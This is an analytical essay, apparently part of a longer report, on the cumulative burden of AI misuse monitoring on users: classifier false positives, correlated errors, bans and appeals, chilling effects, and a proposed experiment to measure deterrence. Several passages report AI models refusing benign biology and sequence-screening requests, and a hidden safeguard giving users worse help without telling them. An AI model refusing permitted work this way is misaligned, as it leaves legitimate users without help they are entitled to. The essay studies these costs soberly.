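If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations, an innocent user who has 20 conversations a month has a 1.98% chance of being flagged at least once that month. That is about 198,000 of the 9,999,000 innocent accounts every month. Over a year of 240 conversations, the chance rises to about 21%, or 2.1 million accounts. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a user who has been flagged once is no more likely than anyone else to be flagged again.

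This example adds account-level analysis, which wrongly flags 0.2% of innocent accounts a month, or about 20,000. An innocent user's monthly chance of being flagged is *a* (1.98%) for the classifier and *b* (0.2%) for account-level analysis. If the company acts on either flag, it affects a + b − ab of innocent users. If it acts only when both layers raise a flag, it affects ab. The example also assumes that the classifier catches 80% of the 1,000 misusers and account-level analysis catches 50%.

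| Rule | Innocent accounts flagged | Misusers flagged | Misusers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 198,000 | 800 | 1 in 249 |
| Account-level analysis alone | 20,000 | 500 | 1 in 41 |
| Either flag | 217,700 | 900 | 1 in 243 |
| Both flags | 400 | 400 | 1 in 2 |

Under the first three rules, nearly everyone flagged is innocent, because innocent accounts outnumber misusers by about 10,000 to one. Requiring both flags looks far better for users, with 400 innocent accounts flagged, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. Requiring both also misses 600 of the 1,000 misusers.

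### When errors fall on the same people

The blog Educated Guesswork divides test errors into random and deterministic ones. Repeating the test may remove a random error, but a deterministic one tends to come back. A classifier's mistakes about a toxicologist are probably deterministic, since she asks about poisons every week.

Let *c* be the chance that account-level analysis also flags an innocent user whom the classifier has wrongly flagged. The share of innocent users with both flags is then a × c. If errors are independent, c is 0.2%, the same as for any other innocent user. But both layers analyze the same chats, so a question that leads one to flag a user wrongly may well do the same with the other. If c is 5%, the both-flags rule flags about 9,900 innocent accounts instead of 400. The number flagged under the either-flag rule falls only slightly, from 217,700 to 208,200.

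Companies know about this problem. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, to make the safeguards less correlated. An assessor can ask the company to measure c by taking the accounts that reviewers cleared after a classifier flag and counting how many account-level analysis had also flagged.

Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose 1% of innocent users, about 100,000 people, do work that resembles misuse, such as nursing, security research or writing crime novels. The classifier wrongly flags 5% of their conversations and about 0.05% of everyone else's. The average is still 0.1% and the total is still about 200,000 wrong flags a month, but half of them fall on that 1%.

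About 164,000 people now get a flag each month instead of 198,000, and 12% get at least one in a year instead of 21%. But 64% of the specialists get at least one in a given month, and nearly all do within a year, averaging twelve each. The 21% figure may therefore overstate how many people are affected while hiding how often some of them are flagged.

This becomes more serious when a company counts flags. OpenAI has used a message telling people that their conversations have "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", and their recent account activity can affect which checks they face. Suppose the example service forgives a single mistake by restricting only accounts with at least two flagged conversations in a month. If errors were independent, this rule would restrict about 1,900 innocent accounts. If specialists were wrongly flagged more often than other users, it would restrict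 about 26,900, of which about 26,400 would belong to specialists.

### What the published rates measure

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier system for weapons-related requests flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a trial on live traffic in December 2025. The paper gives a rate of 0.38% for the version published a year earlier. Both rates include correct flags, so the false positive rates must be somewhat lower.

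These rates are also per query. If each of a user's 20 monthly conversations on the example service contained five queries, a rate of 0.05% would flag about 4.9% of users a month, assuming errors are independent. This classifier covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic runs others alongside it, and their errors accumulate. Five classifiers that each wrongly flagged 0.1% of conversations, independently, would together flag about 9.5% of innocent users a month.

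Recent models have broader safeguards. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that less than 5% of sessions triggered a safeguard, and a weaker model answered some of the requests in those sessions. This rate includes correct flags. The flags surely cluster among people who ask about biology or security. If every session instead had the same 5% chance of a flag, 64% of users would be flagged at least once within 20 sessions.

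At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these diversions by about 85% in testing, but gives no starting rate, so outsiders can't work out how many people still face them. In September, Anthropic reported that the next version, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5.

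"False positive" can also mean different things. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The Fable 5.1 document defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". On that definition, blocking a student's harmless question inside the safety margin is not a false positive, because Anthropic intended the classifier to block it. But Anthropic's August post on biology counts such requests as false positives. An assessor should count every flag on someone who did nothing wrong, because the student gets the same refusal under either definition.

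In tests that use only requests known to be harmless, every flag is a mistake. These tests suggest that specialists are wrongly flagged much more often than other users. An early system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam but 26% of expert-level ones. Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes.

The non-profit SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, but it also refused 4.7% of benign biology requests, up from 1%. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37 of 100 benign sequences, Opus 4.8 with 18 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 with none.

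These tests use difficult questions from one field, so their rates would greatly overstate how often an average user is wrongly flagged. They are a better guide for a chemist. None of them covers novelists or nurses, so an assessor would have to build a test from the kinds of questions those people ask.

Safeguards can also affect live traffic very unevenly. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that one Fable 5 safeguard, aimed at the development of advanced AI models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% or more of it. Many of them were doing what the safeguard targeted, so this is not an error rate, but it shows that an average reveals little about the people most affected.

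OpenAI began rolling out age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026, and the public evidence of its mistakes is mostly anecdotal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who had been put in teen mode and thought that correcting the error would invade their privacy. Such complaints show that mistakes happen but not how often. An assessor needs the share of adults treated as teenagers and the share of teenagers treated as adults. If a system misjudged 1% of the adults on a service with 9 million adult users, 90,000 people would have to choose between teen mode and proving their age.

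Age prediction can also make an error each time it reassesses an account. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a new prediction can move an account into teen mode even if its owner has previously used the adult version.

### What a wrong flag leads to

The mildest result of a wrong flag is a refusal, a delay or an answer from a weaker model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor for unauthorised actions by the AI pauses a task, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops for customers who use the API (the interface for other software).

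A user who can see that she was refused can rephrase her request or complain. Anthropic at first hid the Fable 5 safeguard on AI development from users, so anyone flagged by mistake would have received worse help without knowing why. After protests, the company made the safeguard visible. It told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

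If a flag goes to human review, a stranger reads the chat. Under the either-flag rule, reviewers on the example service would read the chats of about 242 innocent people for every misuser they found. They would clear most of these people, but even careful reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly upheld 1% of the flags on innocent accounts and the company suspended those users, it would suspend about 2,200 innocent people a month, more than twice the number of misusers the stack had flagged. Under the both-flags rule with independent errors, it would suspend about four innocent people a month.

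Companies have milder options than suspension. OpenAI may add monitoring, block more of an account's requests, ask the user to apply for a trusted access programme or withdraw the most sensitive capabilities. It also makes the model more cautious with accounts it rates as higher risk. A wrong flag can therefore lead to more refusals, and the extra monitoring can lead to more flags. OpenAI acknowledges that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" and may catch valuable defensive work.

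A wrong flag can affect people other than the person who triggered it. A business that builds an app on OpenAI's API may send all its customers' requests through one account. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each end user, so that it can restrict one person instead of the whole app.

Users who are wrongly flagged can also be asked to verify their identity. In the discussion thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, users quote a notice from OpenAI saying that people it had rerouted to another model could regain access this way. Security researchers have a strong reason to comply. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, Astra completed 92% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a small program that demonstrates a flaw) when it had the permissions OpenAI gives to approved defenders, and 2.4% without them. A researcher who prefers to stay anonymous therefore loses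 a tool for lawful work, even if no classifier has made what the company would count as a mistake.

The identity check can also go wrong. Anthropic rejects expired documents, digital IDs and temporary paper IDs, and a blurry photo can cause the check to fail. Users get several attempts and can then ask for help through a form. Someone whose only passport has expired may be unable to clear up a mistaken flag that had nothing to do with her identity.

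### Bans and successful appeals

Users banned by Anthropic can appeal, but only after logging in with the banned account, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Consumer users banned for breaking the usage policy can still export their data or delete the account.

Anthropic publishes totals for each half-year. The 2026 figures come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The earlier figures come from its *Platform Security* (2025), the 2025 edition of *System Trust and Reporting*, and the figures it published for late 2025.

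| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period, and the success rate of appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic's totals include bans for misuse and bans for breaching the terms of service or the rules on supported countries, and Anthropic doesn't divide them by reason. The rise could therefore come from a wave of fake accounts, a stricter policy, a worse detector or all of these.

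The 11% applies only to bans that were appealed, so it isn't the share of all bans that were wrong. In the latest period there were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. If the users who didn't appeal were just as likely to be innocent, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That is probably too high, since a scammer with a hundred accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But 42,000 is almost certainly too low, because some innocent people open another account or move to a rival instead of appealing, and reviewers may wrongly reject some appeals.

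Online platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. Those decisions include the removal of individual posts, so they are only loosely comparable with chatbot bans. A low reversal rate can mean that the original decisions were good or that the people hearing appeals are hard to persuade.

The Digital Services Act requires companies to report on moderation decisions, complaints and automated tools, but Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai. The company's published totals omit the figures an assessor most needs: how many different people its classifiers flagged, how many flags each person received, how many of those flags reviewers dismissed and how many people then had to show an ID.

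A company could estimate its wrongful bans fairly cheaply by having staff who weren't involved in the original decisions review a random sample. If they checked 1,000 bans and found 20 mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between about 1% and 3%. For 11.4 million bans, that would mean roughly 110,000 to 340,000 wrongly banned accounts.

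## Estimating how much lawful use is deterred

Figures on wrongful flags and bans leave out the users who avoid both by not asking their questions. Suppose a nurse reads that a chatbot company reported a user to the police, and she stops asking about lethal doses. The classifier can no longer wrongly flag her questions, so the company's error figures improve slightly. A fall in false positives can therefore mean that the classifier got better or that the people it used to flag have stopped asking.

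Monitoring has a *chilling effect* when people refrain from lawful activity because they believe that someone is observing it and that there may be consequences. This effect is probably the hardest part of the cumulative burden to estimate, because the assessor has to count conversations that never took place.

### How being watched changes behaviour

Legal scholars have usually explained chilling effects as fear of punishment. Frederick Schauer argued in 1978 that people who are unsure what the law prohibits also avoid things it allows. Daniel Solove later extended the theory to fear of privacy harms. In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), Jonathon Penney argues that fear is only part of the explanation, and that people under observation also do more of what they think others expect of them, often without any particular punishment in mind.

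If the nurse fears punishment, she drops her question. If she is conforming, she may still ask it, but in a blander form that a suspicious reader would approve of. An assessor who counts only missing conversations would overlook these blander questions.

*The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) proposes a model of how the chilling effect arises. Dataveillance is the automated, continuous collection and analysis of people's digital traces. First, a news report, an uncomfortably well-targeted advert or something similar draws a person's attention to it. She then feels watched, expects that what she types could hurt her, and holds back.

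In this model, the provider's actual monitoring affects a user's behaviour only through what she notices or hears about it, so a layer that nobody knows about has no deterrent effect. A false rumour can deter many people, as the mistaken report that Anthropic had dropped a subpoena requirement could have done. In a survey that Penney described in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017), people who knew more about news stories on the US National Security Agency (NSA) were more likely to say that government surveillance would make them hold back.

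How much lawful use is deterred also depends on the consequences people expect. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) reviews research finding that views related to period-tracking apps fell after the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling. The ruling made it more dangerous to have this data recorded, although it did not change what the apps collected.

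A company could therefore reduce the chilling effect, at least for a while, by saying little about its monitoring. But European law requires companies to tell users how they use personal data, and undisclosed practices tend to become public. An assessor should estimate both how much lawful use people give up now and how much they would give up if they knew everything in the inventory. A company shouldn't get credit if the first estimate is low only because users don't know what happens to their chats.

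Some people doubt that a chilling effect should count against whoever does the monitoring. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that people who had taken costly precautions against government surveillance could not challenge it in court, because their injuries were self-inflicted. Penney replies that research has since documented the effect in many settings. The Court's objection is still somewhat persuasive when the fear comes from a rumour, because the remedy is then to correct the rumour, but much less so when users have read an accurate description of the monitoring and reacted sensibly to it.

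### Six weeks of news about surveillance

The best test of the theory so far is an experiment by Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*. In September and October 2023, they sent a prompt every three days to internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. They analysed the answers of a representative sample of 827 people who had completed at least 12 of the 19 prompts.

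Each prompt contained a short notice and a news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. Participants had a 70% chance, drawn separately for each prompt, of seeing a version that mentioned data surveillance. For example, one control article covered new abortion bans in American states. The surveillance version reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps because they feared how the data might be used under a ban. Participants thought the study was about how people read news online.

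After each article, participants answered questions about three kinds of behaviour:

- **Searching:** whether they felt comfortable looking up sensitive information on the topic. Those who did had to paste in a link they had found.
- **Sharing an opinion:** how comfortable they would feel giving their view online, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- **Disclosing:** a personal question, such as whether they had had a Covid vaccination, which they could decline to answer because they did not feel comfortable doing so online.

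Because the draw was repeated at every prompt, the researchers could compare each person's answers after surveillance articles with their answers after control articles. Surveillance articles lowered comfort with sharing an opinion by 0.17 points, the odds of being comfortable with searching by 13%, and the odds of being comfortable with disclosing by 23%.

These effects are small. If 80% of people would be comfortable searching after a control article, an odds ratio of 0.87 lowers that to about 78%. If 90% would answer the personal question, an odds ratio of 0.77 lowers that to about 87%. The effect on opinions varied between people, plausibly from a drop of 0.50 points to a rise of 0.17. A few participants seem to have become more willing to speak, perhaps out of defiance.

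The true effect could be larger, since some of the 33 participants who joined focus groups said they held back less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university. It could also be smaller, since the researchers asked their questions straight after the article, when any effect should be strongest.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from feeling watched. Average agreement with statements such as "My every move is watched online" was 3.69 out of 5 after control articles and 3.77 after surveillance articles, a smaller difference than the drop in comfort with sharing opinions. The surveillance articles may have worked partly by making the topic itself seem risky.

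### What the experiment shows about accumulation

Festic and colleagues also compared participants who, by chance, had received different numbers of surveillance articles. Those who had received more were less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing personal information. The researchers estimate that the share of topics a person would be comfortable searching is about 4 percentage points lower for someone who received 15 surveillance articles than for someone who received 11.

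This is the closest thing to a measurement of a cumulative chilling effect, but it is weak evidence. Three tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive even if no such effect exists. The researchers conclude that total exposure was not robustly associated with lower comfort.

But the two null results are not good evidence against accumulation either. Most participants received between 11 and 15 surveillance articles, and almost nobody received fewer than five, so the study mostly compared high exposure with slightly higher exposure. If each article lowered opinions by 0.17 points, but only momentarily, someone who received surveillance articles every time would average 0.17 points lower than someone who never received one. The estimated difference was 0.42 points, but it was so uncertain that the true figure could be zero, 0.17 or 0.9.

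Changes over the six weeks don't settle the question. *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance* (Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary analysis of the same experiment, found that the sense of being watched rose from 3.53 to 3.80. Comfort with disclosing personal information fell, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the effect accumulates because people had not fully recovered from one article before the next arrived. But comfort with sharing opinions rose from 2.45 to 2.88, and searching showed no clear trend in their regression. The topics changed from prompt to prompt and nearly everyone saw many surveillance articles, so these trends could have other causes.

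The experiment varied how often people read about surveillance, not how many monitoring systems applied to them. The researchers never told participants, for example, that a service already storing their messages would also start checking their passports. The results show that awareness of surveillance can make people slightly less comfortable with lawful activity, but not whether a second layer of monitoring has as much effect as the first.

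### Wikipedia and Google after Snowden

Before the Swiss experiment, much of the evidence came from studies of a single event, Edward Snowden's disclosure in June 2013 of PRISM, an NSA programme for collecting data from internet companies. Penney (2016) compared traffic to 48 privacy-sensitive English Wikipedia articles before and after that month, using more than 81 million page views, and found a significant fall. Marthews and Tucker (2017) examined 523,340 observations of Google search volumes from 41 countries and found that searches fell both for terms that might interest a government and for personally sensitive terms. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* reports that Catherine Tucker was initially sceptical.

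These studies have a big advantage over surveys because they record what people did on services they were already using. However, exposure to the Snowden revelations wasn't randomised, so some of the decline in Wikipedia traffic could have had other causes. For example, interest in terrorism rises and falls with wars and attacks. Marthews and Tucker partly addressed this by also tracking neutral search terms.

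Aggregate traffic also can't show where the missing readers went. Rosso and colleagues (2020) found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose sharply from June 2013, so some people evidently switched services instead of giving up their questions. Anyone assessing a chatbot has to make the same distinction, because people who stop asking it health questions may now ask a rival, a doctor or nobody.

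In an experiment that Reason (2016) describes, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff tested how surveillance affects political speech by asking people about American airstrikes and whether they would comment on them online. Those who thought their opinion was in the minority were less willing to comment. People who thought they were in the majority but believed that government surveillance was necessary were also less willing, so surveillance can deter even people who approve of it.

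Stoycheff's 2023 experiment with 540 Americans is more relevant to a monitoring stack. Some participants saw a cookie notice, which suggested surveillance, and others saw a notice about content moderation. Both notices provoked negative feelings, but only the cookie notice had a chilling effect. If this carries over to chatbots, a visible refusal may deter people less than knowing that the company records what they ask.

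Evidence from authoritarian states is harder to apply. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey experiment in Kazakhstan in which perceived surveillance discouraged political expression. People there have more reason to fear the state than most chatbot users in Zurich or Chicago do.

### Studies that found little or nothing

Telling people more about data collection does not always make them hold back. In *Is knowledge power?*, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) studied 500 participants, mostly female Austrian students. They taught some participants facts about data collection and others how to protect themselves. Neither kind of knowledge significantly changed what people did, and those who learned the facts reported fewer chilling effects over time.

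This seems to contradict the Swiss result, but the two studies gave people different things to read. An article about women deleting their apps suggests danger, while a factual lesson may replace a vague fear with a more limited one. If so, a company might reduce the chilling effect by explaining exactly what each layer does. That would be a reason for companies to publish their inventories, though one sample of students is not enough to rely on.

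Critics of the NetzDG, a German law passed to reduce hate speech on social media, feared that it would make people censor themselves. Maaß and colleagues (2024) studied more than 7 million comments on ten public Facebook pages run by German parties and media outlets. The share of deleted comments rose slightly in the two months after the law came into effect, but the number and tone of comments showed no further sign of self-censorship. This is good evidence about people who argue in public under their own accounts, but weaker evidence about people who ask private questions. The law also concerned removing posts rather than monitoring users.

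Fear can also coexist with more activity. Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong before and after its national security law and found no direct chilling effect on expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, and this fear was associated with more careful privacy management and more political engagement. Claire Segijn and a colleague ran a smaller survey of American and Dutch media users and found that some responded to corporate surveillance by using media less and others by using it more.

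The evidence also conflicts on who is most affected. Penney's survey found larger effects on women and younger people. In the Swiss experiment, women and older people were less comfortable to begin with, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that articles about surveillance affected any group more than others. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that one group is deterred more than others without testing this on the service being assessed.

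### What chatbot users fear and what they do

Many chatbot users say they worry about privacy. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents doubted that their conversations would stay private. Yet 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 13% legal questions.

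The survey can't show whether the worry makes a difference, because it can't show how many people would have discussed their health if they had not been worried, or what the 47% left out. Someone may ask about headaches but not mention her drinking. To measure a chilling effect, researchers have to compare what people do with what they would do under less monitoring, and high levels of concern or use don't provide that comparison.

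In an experiment within the same survey, each participant judged 30 short scenarios about sharing ChatGPT conversations. Asking for consent, anonymising the data and removing personal details made the sharing seem more acceptable. The type of recipient (a hospital, a technology company or a government agency) and the purpose (fighting terrorism or personalising adverts) made no detectable difference. A worthy aim such as preventing misuse may therefore reassure users less than a company expects.

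Interviews give a better idea of what people fear. Nine participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried about government access to conversations on reproductive health. One imagined that certain prompts and an IP address could mark her as someone in Texas looking up abortion. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), users of AI companions described feeling constantly monitored by moderation, and one feared being reported by the service for expressing political dissatisfaction. People who have been falsely flagged have a more concrete reason for such fears. The interviews show that these fears exist but not how common they are.

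Some people say they have changed how they use AI assistants. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) found that 29% of people who used an assistant at work and 37% of those who used one in their free time said they did not give it sensitive information. Another 22% of the work users said they always altered sensitive inputs. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said a privacy panel had made them more careful, and one had begun to remove or fake personal details.

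Much of users' caution is ordinary prudence. The assessor should count use as deterred only when someone goes without help they wanted, such as a man who never asks for advice about his debts. A user who deletes a client's bank details before asking for help with a letter still gets the letter and loses nothing worth protecting. Some caution also has causes other than misuse monitoring, such as an employer's rules or the fear that the company will train models on users' chats.

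Records of actual conversations show that people still disclose a great deal. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants revealed personal data in 35% of their conversations and in 51% of those about health. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people did not confide less in a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions than in an ordinary one. They may have shared slightly more, averaging 3.34 disclosures against 3.04, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Memory shows users that their conversations are stored, so this result is some evidence against a large chilling effect from logging. But memory also helps the user, unlike a misuse log, and that benefit could have offset a deterrent effect.

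Self-reports suggest a much larger effect than experiments do. In a 2020 Swiss survey, between 20% and 45% of internet users said that surveillance made them hold back, depending on the activity. The two results are compatible because the survey asked about everything people already avoid, while the experiment measured the effect of one more article on people who live with surveillance every day. Using the survey figure for a single company would therefore attribute to it the effect of surveillance across the whole internet, while using only the experimental figure would leave out anything users gave up long ago.

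An assessor has no good reason to assume that monitoring deters only trivial questions. In a study of 898 Swiss internet users, Daoust-Braun and colleagues found that the more often people noticed surveillance, the more they reported holding back, and that a strong felt need to search, comment or disclose did not weaken this link. The evidence is limited because the participants had just completed the six-week experiment, and because the study took all its measurements at one time and so can't establish what caused what.

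### Does the effect grow with each layer?

No study in this literature has varied the number of monitoring layers on one service. The chilling effect could grow in at least three ways: each layer could deter roughly as many extra people as the last, the effect could level off, or it could jump when the company adds one particular layer.

The main evidence for steady growth is the Swiss result for searching. InDepthNews' *Constant digital monitoring is quieting public voices worldwide* also describes a United Nations study that treats surveillance measures as one connected system whose harm compounds. The study covers 84 countries and territories, according to Tech Policy Press' *The quiet erosion of collective action under digital surveillance*. It examines activists and associations, some of whom risk detention, and does not isolate the effect of each measure. It makes compounding plausible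 for these groups but does not show that it happens to chatbot users.

Some evidence suggests that deterrence levels off as layers of monitoring are added. In the Swiss experiment, participants' sense of being watched was high from the start and grew more slowly as the weeks went on. A person who already assumes that the company reads everything has little reason to react to another layer. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. About 17% seemed resigned to the idea that no control could really protect them.

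A fourth layer of monitoring may deter few more people because users have stopped caring, or because the first three layers have already driven away everyone with a sensitive question. A levelling curve is therefore not necessarily good news. An assessor can tell which explanation is right by checking how many people still ask sensitive questions.

Penney's work suggests that an identity check would sharply increase deterrence, because it turns monitoring of an account into monitoring of a named person. He compared survey scenarios and found the weakest chilling effect for a general law on online speech, a stronger one for surveillance and the strongest for a legal threat addressed to the participant personally. He plots these results as a "chilling effects curve" that rises with personalisation. The order of the scenarios is informative, but the shape of the curve is not, because he fitted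 a quadratic to three levels of personalisation and a quadratic can pass through any three averages exactly. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and a legal threat is far more frightening than a request for ID.

Kwesi and colleagues provide the closest evidence on chatbots. Their participants rated how various controls would change their willingness to use a chatbot for emotional support. They rated multifactor authentication, which requires a code or fingerprint as well as a password, much lower than the ability to delete conversations (odds ratio 0.40), although they considered the two about equally protective. One participant refused to use a chatbot for emotional support because "my conversation could be legally linked to me".

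The comparison was with a very popular feature, so it does not show that authentication put people off in absolute terms. Many participants liked multifactor authentication because it kept a spouse or friend out of their chats. Others disliked it, mainly because of the hassle. A passport check causes at least as much hassle and also ties the chats to a legal name, but it does not by itself keep a spouse out of the account, which was the main attraction of multifactor authentication. Users of AI companions were similarly reluctant to reveal their real identity, even when they accepted that age checks could protect children.

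A jump in deterrence at the identity check is the most plausible of the three patterns, but the evidence for it is indirect. An assessor should not estimate the total effect by multiplying the effect of one layer by four, or assume that adding a passport check to three existing layers will deter few additional users because they are used to monitoring.

### An experiment that could tell

A company could answer much of this question by randomizing truthful notices. Suppose the example service runs all four layers on everyone but randomly chooses which ones to describe to each user in a short on-screen message, giving 16 possible combinations. Users who are told about none of the layers see an unrelated message of the same length. Everyone can still read the full privacy policy, so the company deceives nobody about what it does.

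The main outcome would be the share of users who ask at least one question on a sensitive but lawful topic, such as health, in the following month. The table gives invented results for six of the 16 groups under each pattern.

| Layers described in the notice | Steady growth | Levelling off | Jump at identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Classifier | 19% | 17% | 20% |
| Classifier and log | 18% | 16% | 20% |
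| Classifier, log and account-level analysis | 17% | 16% | 20% |
| All four | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Identity check only | 19% | 17% | 16% |

All three patterns give 16% when the notice describes the whole stack, so comparing the full stack with no layers could not distinguish them. The last row is needed because the identity check would otherwise always come fourth, and a drop there might be a reaction to the length of the list. In a fourth possible pattern, the identity check alone would leave the share at 20%, but all four layers together would lower it to 16%. People would then be reacting to the link between their name and their stored chats, which would be the clearest evidence of a burden that arises only when the layers are combined.

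To detect a drop from 20% to 19% reliably, the company would need about 25,000 accounts in each group. All 16 groups would take 400,000 accounts, or 4% of those on the service. The experiment should run for several months, because users' first reaction may fade.

Measuring the outcome is awkward because it requires knowing what people asked, and if staff read the chats, the experiment would add to the burden it is supposed to measure. Software could instead sort conversations by topic and report only the total for each group. The company could also survey some participants with the eight-question corporate surveillance version of the scale in *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026). The survey would help detect people who still ask but phrase their questions more cautiously. An outside ethics board should approve the notices and be able to stop the trial,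 because a notice might deter someone from seeking urgent help.

Notices can show how knowing about an identity check affects use, but not how having to pass one does. If the company already plans to extend its checks, it can randomise the order in which accounts face them and compare users who have to show ID now, users who know they will have to later, and users who have heard nothing. The difference between the second and third groups is the effect of expecting a check. Any further drop in use in the first group comes from the check itself, including the trouble of finding a passport.

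An easier method, for a company that has already introduced identity checks or publicised its referrals to the police, is to compare monthly topic totals from before and after the announcement, as Penney did with Wikipedia. The company would need neutral topics for comparison, and the result would be less certain because other news in the same week may have affected the totals.

### A range for the example service

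Until someone runs such an experiment, the assessor can only give a range. Suppose 20% of the example service's users, or 2 million people, would ask a health question in a given month. Suppose also that knowing about the stack reduced the odds of asking by as much as an article about surveillance reduced the odds of feeling comfortable searching. The share would then fall to about 17.9%, and about 210,000 fewer people would ask each month.

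This figure is a rough illustration, not an upper limit. Treating a brief change in comfort as a lasting change in behaviour probably exaggerates the effect, while assuming that four layers deter no more people than one article does may understate it. Given the null results, the low end of the range should be zero. The range is too wide for the estimate alone to justify removing a layer, but the estimate does justify asking the company to run the test.

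The assessor should also find out which questions people stopped asking and where else they could have asked them. A nurse can look up a dose in a reference book, but one participant in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots, had asked an AI how their sexual orientation might change after transitioning because they were still in the closet and did not want to ask a friend.

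## Measuring what each layer adds to protection

If a company drops a monitoring layer to reduce the privacy burden on its users, a fraud or an attack that the layer would have stopped may go ahead. The victims have no say in how the service treats its users, so an assessor has to examine the protection as carefully as the burden. The most important figure is how much protection each layer adds to the others, and companies rarely publish it.

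### Misuse that no single request shows

The best reason to keep layers that look redundant is that some misuse can't be seen in any one conversation. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which the company's classifiers can detect only by looking across many requests. A single request from an extortionist may look like ordinary programming.

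Some arithmetic shows why looking at many requests helps. One account in 10,000 on the example service belongs to a serious misuser, so the odds that a given account is misused start at 1 to 9,999. Suppose an account sends slightly suspicious requests, each of which a misuser is 1.5 times as likely to send as an innocent user. After one request, the chance of misuse is about 1 in 6,700, and no sensible reviewer would act on that. But if the requests are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5. The chance of misuse is about 25% after 20 requests and 95% after 30, when the odds are about 19 to 1:

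1.5³⁰ ÷ 9,999 ≈ 191,751 ÷ 9,999 ≈ 19

When a misuser and legitimate users send the same kind of request, a classifier that scores one request at a time can only flag all of them or miss the misuser, but account-level analysis can tell them apart.

Assuming independence overstates the evidence from repeated signals, though. A software tester who clicks a button once will probably click it another 29 times, and the later clicks add almost no evidence. If the analysis counts each click as new evidence, it will assign a very high probability of misuse to an innocent person.

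Patterns of misuse can also extend across accounts. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing, and an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier disruption. An investigator who saw only one account in a cluster might ban it and leave the rest running. Stored logs help investigators find the other accounts, and identity checks help keep banned users from returning.

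### What the threat reports count

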